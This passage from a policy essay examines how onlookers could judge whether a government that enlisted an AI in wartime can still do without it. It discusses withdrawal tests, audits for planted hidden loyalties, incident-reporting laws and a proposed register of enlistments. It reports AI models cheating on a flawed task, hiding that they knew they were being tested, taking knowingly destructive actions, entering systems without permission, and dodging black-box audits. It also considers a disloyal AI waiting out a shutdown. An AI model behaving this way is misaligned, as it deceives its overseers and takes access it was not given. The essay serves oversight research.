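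Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of a larger set of such traps, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an AI's good behaviour in artificial traps may partly reflect how well it recognises them.

### Switching the AI off

A government can test whether it could survive a betrayal without waiting for one. It can cut off the AI's access in one district for two days and have its own staff move the fuel and pay the soldiers. If that goes well, it can repeat the test without warning in a more important district for a week.

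Suppose the army in that district needs 60 tonnes of fuel a day, and the AI delivers 100. In the first month, staff working without the AI manage 70. Six months later the AI delivers 120, but the staff manage only 45. Anyone who looked only at deliveries would think the enlistment was going better than ever. The withdrawal test would show that the army could no longer do without the AI, and could show it before that dependence caused harm.

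When the government switches the AI off to test whether it can cope alone, failure is stronger evidence than success. A very short test can be too harsh, because staff who are out of practice may do badly for the first few days and then recover. It can also be too easy, because the district may still be using supplies that the AI delivered the week before. A disloyal AI that was still weak might let the government switch it off and wait to be switched on again, and it might also have copies elsewhere. A successful test therefore shows that the government could cope without the AI during the test, but not that the AI is loyal.

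Such a test is risky during a siege, so few governments would start at the front line. They could start in a quiet district or with a less urgent job, such as civilian payroll. If a government is afraid to try even that, it already depends on the AI.

The test also depends on who controls the passwords, the codes that authorise payments and the machines on which the AI runs. If the AI issues the staff's passwords, ministers may be able to switch it off only with its help. If a foreign company runs the AI, the company can switch it off but ministers perhaps can't. If the government downloads a model instead, it avoids that problem but has to contain the AI without the supplier's help. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, notes that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download can no longer revoke access if harm emerges.

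AI developers restrict a model's access when they are unsure of its aims. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it limits what its models can reach and do. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. An enlisted AI would be much harder to contain, because a system that runs an army's supplies needs access to the army's networks.

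### Looking inside the model

Onlookers would need this evidence much less if an audit could establish an AI's aims directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says the company combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods can yet establish whether a model is loyal.

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each model not to disclose it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

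With ordinary conversation alone, one of the investigator's ten guesses was right 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-only methods. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the secret. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22 per cent with the hardest.

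Real audits could be better or worse than this. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small AI as the investigator, and a stronger one might find more. But secrets planted by brief training may be easier to find than aims that develop gradually. A ministry with ten guesses, one of them right, would still have to work out which one.

Suppose audits caught disloyal AIs at these rates and never raised a false alarm. A government that thought its AI equally likely to be loyal or disloyal could then raise its estimate of loyalty to 70 per cent after a clean audit with the 58 per cent success rate, but only to 56 per cent after one with the 22 per cent rate. In the earlier example with a mixture of patient and clumsy AIs, six months of good service raised the estimate to 58 per cent. The audit with the higher success rate would therefore be more informative than six months of service, and much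 quicker.

Questioning a model from outside seems especially poor at detecting deliberate secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that such questioning revealed nothing unless the auditors already knew whom the model served. Inspecting the training data worked better, but a government in a crisis is unlikely to have that data.

Methods for reading a model's internal activity are improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one AI module to put this activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must contain real information about the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it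 was being tested but didn't say so. Auditors with this tool also investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully, sometimes without seeing its training data. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, though, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

Such methods can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. Anthropic reports that when its Claude Mythos 5 model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, its internal activity indicated that it knew they were transgressive. This is useful evidence about a particular action, but it falls far short of a complete account of what the model wants or what it would do with an army.

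Models' ability to recognise tests is a problem for audits too. Britain's AI Security Institute found that neither of two recent Anthropic models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

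More realistic tests would help. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which an AI auditor repeatedly criticises and revises its own test scenario. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of comparisons in which the test seemed more realistic than real use from 10 to 26 per cent, still well short of the roughly 50 per cent that a perfect imitation would reach. Meanwhile, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

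The results of an audit of one government's AI may also not apply to another's. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same surrounding software raised one model to the top score on a measure and left another model's score unchanged. A model that passed an audit as a planning assistant could behave differently once it had a treasury's passwords and different instructions.

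Auditors should be harder to fool if they combine several kinds of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last question matters most for interpreting the others, since a lack of known attempts means little if nobody could have detected one.

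### How far each finding should move an onlooker

The table ranks the evidence by how much a good result should encourage someone who is thinking of copying another's decision to enlist an AI. The ranking is a judgement, and it gives extra weight to evidence that can be available before that person decides.

| Evidence | Effect of a good result | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, realistic withdrawal tests by a government that holds the keys | Large | Very large |
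| A traced list of enlistments old enough to show late costs | Large, if there are many | Very large |
| Comparison with similar factions that refused | Moderate | Moderate |
| Audit of the model's internal activity and training data | Small to moderate | Large |
| Early success rate corrected for hidden failures | Small | Moderate |
| Clean records of AIs that had no chance to seize power | Very small | Very large |
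| One celebrated early win | Almost none | Does not apply |

A list of old cases, each traced to its outcome, would be the best evidence if onlookers could wait for it. Withdrawal tests, in which a government tries to work without its AI, come first because they can be run in days and are hard to fake. A disloyal AI can't easily restore the skills of supply officers who are out of practice. But a test shows only whether that government could withdraw from its own AI. Another government would have to run its own tests, starting on a small scale before it handed over anything it couldn't take back.

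Bad results generally deserve more weight than good ones. For example, after incidents in cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Better audits would change the ranking. Suppose an audit could find 95 per cent of hidden loyalties, including ones the auditors hadn't planted. An onlooker who had given the AI an even chance of being loyal could raise that to about 95 per cent after a clean result. That result would deserve more weight than anything else the onlooker could learn in a week. But it wouldn't show whether the government could manage without the AI, because a state can become dependent on a loyal one.

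## Who could collect that evidence during a crisis

Someone has to run the withdrawal tests, trace the old cases and record the results, and onlookers have to believe those results. A government at war has little time for this work and good reasons to hide what it finds. No organisation has the job of recording enlistments. The evidence on who could do this work comes from aviation, from the laws and pledges on AI incidents as they stood in December 2026, and from past attempts to find out what governments were hiding.

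### How pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but not TWA's. The magazine Flying describes the American system for reporting near misses as a response to a fatal accident that exposed this failure to share information.

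The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a safety reporting system in April 1975. Within months it had NASA collect the reports, because people would say more to an agency that wasn't their regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else can report. They write their names on a strip attached to the form. NASA stamps the strip and sends it back as a receipt without keeping a copy. It deletes anything else that might identify the people involved, then publishes what it has learned (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021).

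The receipt can spare a pilot a penalty. If the FAA hears of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the pilot had a clean record for five years. The FAA can't use the report itself against anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident, in which case NASA passes it on with the names attached.

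A pilot who has nearly hit another plane therefore gains by reporting it. By 2012 NASA had received a million reports in 36 years without breaching confidentiality, and was receiving more than 60,000 a year, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. The reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during take-off, landing and other critical parts of a flight.

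NASA (2017) describes the voluntary reporting system for pilots as a way to learn and generate hypotheses, not as a means of enforcement. Voluntary reports can show what goes wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many pilots did not report.

War would remove most of the conditions that make NASA's reporting programme for pilots work. The programme doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents. A supply officer who reports that the AI has lost a convoy may be committing a crime by revealing a military secret, and the loss itself is an accident rather than a near miss. Deleting names hides a pilot because there are many thousands of pilots, but it wouldn't hide an officer if only four knew about the AI. Pilots also trust NASA because it has kept its word for decades, and a government that may fall within months can't credibly make the same promise.

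Pilots can still report on paper, by post, and that option would be well worth copying in a ministry whose AI carries all the messages.

### What AI companies have to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (*Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself out of secure storage. It has ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final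 report within 60 days after that.

The code also defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A near miss alone doesn't require an incident report, but it can require the company to revise its risk report on the model. The European Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Pilots get more protection than that because the FAA waives the penalty.

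California's law, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means, roughly, that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause over $1 billion of damage in certain specified ways;
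- a developer or user loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties with a shorter deadline. Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

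The other arrangements are promises. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to have an outside auditor check whether their safety controls work. The auditors will report to a committee of each company's own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the results may be hard to compare.

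The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closer to what onlookers need. Its signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared collection, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

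Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Other countries have yet to negotiate its terms.

| Arrangement | Who receives reports | First report due | What others can read |
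|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | Summaries of safety frameworks and risk reports, where necessary |
| California SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 |
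| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Committee of the company's board | No date | No date for publishing audits |
| Paris Call | Not settled | No date | Test results that aren't sensitive |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

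Both states exempt the individual reports from their public-records laws. A government thinking of enlisting an AI would therefore learn about a failure months later, if at all, and only as part of a total. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California also has no systematic way to check that companies comply and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

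AI suppliers sometimes disclose failures themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. But an outside organisation can discover a break-in for itself, which gives a company a reason to disclose it first. If a ministry's AI miscounted the fuel, nobody outside the ministry would notice, so there would be no such pressure to disclose the error.

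### Where the military falls

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* adds that this exemption covers a civilian system when an army uses it, even unmodified. The Act still applies to a system sold for both civilian and military purposes, but not to its military use.

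This exclusion may have a gap, because it refers to AI systems, while the duty to report incidents falls on developers of models. A company that sells one model to banks and armies is still the developer of that model. A lawyer could therefore argue that the company must report a serious failure wherever it happens, though the company would have little reason to make that argument itself.

National security is also hard to separate from public security, as Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, observes. In the invented civil war, the same AI might move fuel for the army, the police and the hospitals. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Tech Policy Press for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the line between civilian and military AI is blurring while military use stays largely unregulated.

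California's exclusion is narrower. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York's has the same exception, according to IRMI. But only two of California's four kinds of incident depend on that definition. Read literally, the law still requires a developer to report a loss of control that killed someone during an American military operation, though a court might disagree. The exception also doesn't mention foreign governments. If a foreign army lost control of a Californian company's model and people died, the company would apparently have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, provided it found out.

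Most failed enlistments would not fit any of the four kinds of incident. The one about deception covers an AI that deceives its developer, but not one that deceives the ministry using it. That AI would count only after someone was hurt or the damage became catastrophic. A state that slowly became unable to function without a loyal AI would have no single event to report.

The accord and the Paris Call mainly cover how companies control and test their models, not how armies use them. A government could also easily decide that a military failure was too sensitive for the public collection. These arrangements would help reveal a dangerous model, but hardly any of them would let onlookers learn how an enlistment had turned out.

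### Witnesses with motives

The developer is the only outsider likely to know how many attempts there have been, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can see roughly which governments use it and for what. It can't see this once a customer downloads the model or runs it on a sealed military network. The company also wants to sell to other governments, and when something goes wrong it has an interest in blaming the customer's data or staff.

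Officials who flee know more about what happened inside the ministry, but they may say whatever gets them asylum or revenge. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. American leaders used the story to argue for war. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had invented it to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Another defector, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, had told United Nations inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true. At the time, outsiders could not easily tell which man to believe.

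Documents helped more than testimony. After Hussein Kamel fled, Iraq handed over boxes of weapons records that inspectors could compare with other evidence. Likewise, an officer who leaves with the depot's paper receipts is a better witness than one who brings only a verbal account. Electronic logs would be weaker evidence if the AI had kept them.

Rival intelligence services can intercept messages and photograph depots. They will readily publicise an enemy's failure, but may stay silent if speaking would reveal how they found out, or if they would prefer to let another enemy repeat the mistake.

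Journalists have less to gain from a particular answer, and they can talk to soldiers' families and refugees. But they need newsworthy events, and payroll staff forgetting how to run a payroll is hardly news. Even after the school bombing at Minab, software's role took half a year to become public.

Neutral inspectors would be the most credible witnesses, but they need permission to enter. In the months before the Iraq war, United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no sign of the weapons programmes that American officials had described. The inspectors were right, but the invasion went ahead anyway. Being believed afterwards is therefore not enough if decision-makers have other reasons to act.

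Inspectors can work in the middle of a war. From September 2022, the International Atomic Energy Agency kept staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which was on the front line and under Russian occupation. The staff reported explosions and power cuts but generally didn't say which side had caused them. The Red Cross visits prisoners of war and reports its findings confidentially to the government holding the prisoners. Inspectors often have to accept limits like these in return for access, much as the outside investigators of OpenAI's agents had to let the company choose the dates. Inspectors who had to keep their findings confidential could help the government that had enlisted the AI, but not the three governments watching it.

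Nearly every witness has a motive to distort, so onlookers should give the most weight to statements that hurt the speaker's own side. A supplier's admission that its AI failed is stronger evidence than an enemy's claim that it did. Likewise, an enemy who concedes that the AI is moving fuel remarkably well is probably telling the truth on that point.

### Publish or keep quiet

Publishing failures would slow imitation. In the earlier model, a bad practice had a 40 per cent chance of lasting forever when onlookers heard about only 30 per cent of failures. When they heard about 60 per cent, the practice was certain to end, after about 13 enlistments on average. Exposing only some of the hidden failures could therefore be enough to end a bad practice, although these numbers are invented.

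The case for secrecy is strong while the fighting lasts, because admitting a failure shows the enemy where to attack. A detailed account of a failed enlistment might also encourage other governments to try one. If it failed because nobody checked the stock, a minister elsewhere may decide that his own government can safely enlist an AI as long as it checks the stock. An account of how investigators caught a disloyal AI could help later AIs avoid being caught, if it ended up in their training data. Witnesses will also say less if they expect their testimony to appear in a newspaper.

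These objections mostly concern details that onlookers don't need. A minister deciding whether to enlist an AI needs to know that another government tried it, how long ago, what the AI controlled and whether the government could still switch it off, but not where the depots are. NASA similarly shares lessons from pilots' safety reports without naming the pilots. With only a few enlistments in the world, though, even the outcome alone might identify the government.

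Governments that already use the same model, however, need the technical details at once. They could get them privately, perhaps through the alerts promised in Paris.

A neutral body could hold back the public version until the fighting stopped, but in the model, a delay of 20 decisions raised the number of factions that tried a bad practice from five to about 40. A delay of a few weeks to protect an army seems reasonable. After the war, the case for secrecy is weak because it mostly protects the people who approved the enlistment.

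### What to set up beforehand

Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients, so a trial with a disappointing result at least leaves a record. Governments could similarly agree to register enlistments before the AI gets access to anything. Each entry would list the model, what it would control and who held the passwords. It would also set review dates, perhaps after 6, 12 and 24 months, when somebody would ask whether the government had run its fuel and payroll without the AI and how that had gone. Statisticians would then know the total number of enlistments and could treat a government's failure to answer as a warning.

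The register wouldn't have to reveal military secrets. A government could seal its entry and give the register only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Anyone who later sees the document can use the code to check that nobody has altered it, but the code doesn't reveal the document's contents. The register could publish the number of entries immediately. A hash is useless if the document is destroyed when the capital falls, so a neutral country would have to keep a sealed copy and open it if a review date passed without a reply from the government.

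Few desperate governments would volunteer to register an enlistment. Suppliers, allies or lenders could make registration a condition of their help, and suppliers have the most leverage because only a few companies make the most capable models. But a company that insisted on registration might lose the sale to one that didn't. A downloaded AI would come with no such condition, and neither would an escaped AI offering its services. The register would miss some of the most dangerous enlistments, and the governments that did register would probably be the more careful ones. Both effects would make the recorded success rate too high.

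Some preparations don't need the cooperation of a government in crisis. Legislators could require developers to report when a customer loses control of an AI or can no longer manage without it, even if nobody was hurt. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already tells companies to keep incident records for at least five years, which is long enough for a two-year review. Safe countries could offer asylum to officials who bring records of a failed enlistment, and could decide now who would check those records.

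Governments at peace could also test the register on their own agencies. A port authority or tax office that hands its operations to an AI could file an entry, name its reviewers and spend a few days each year working without the system. The people running the register would then have some practice, and a few two-year-old cases, before the first government in crisis asked them how earlier cases had turned out.
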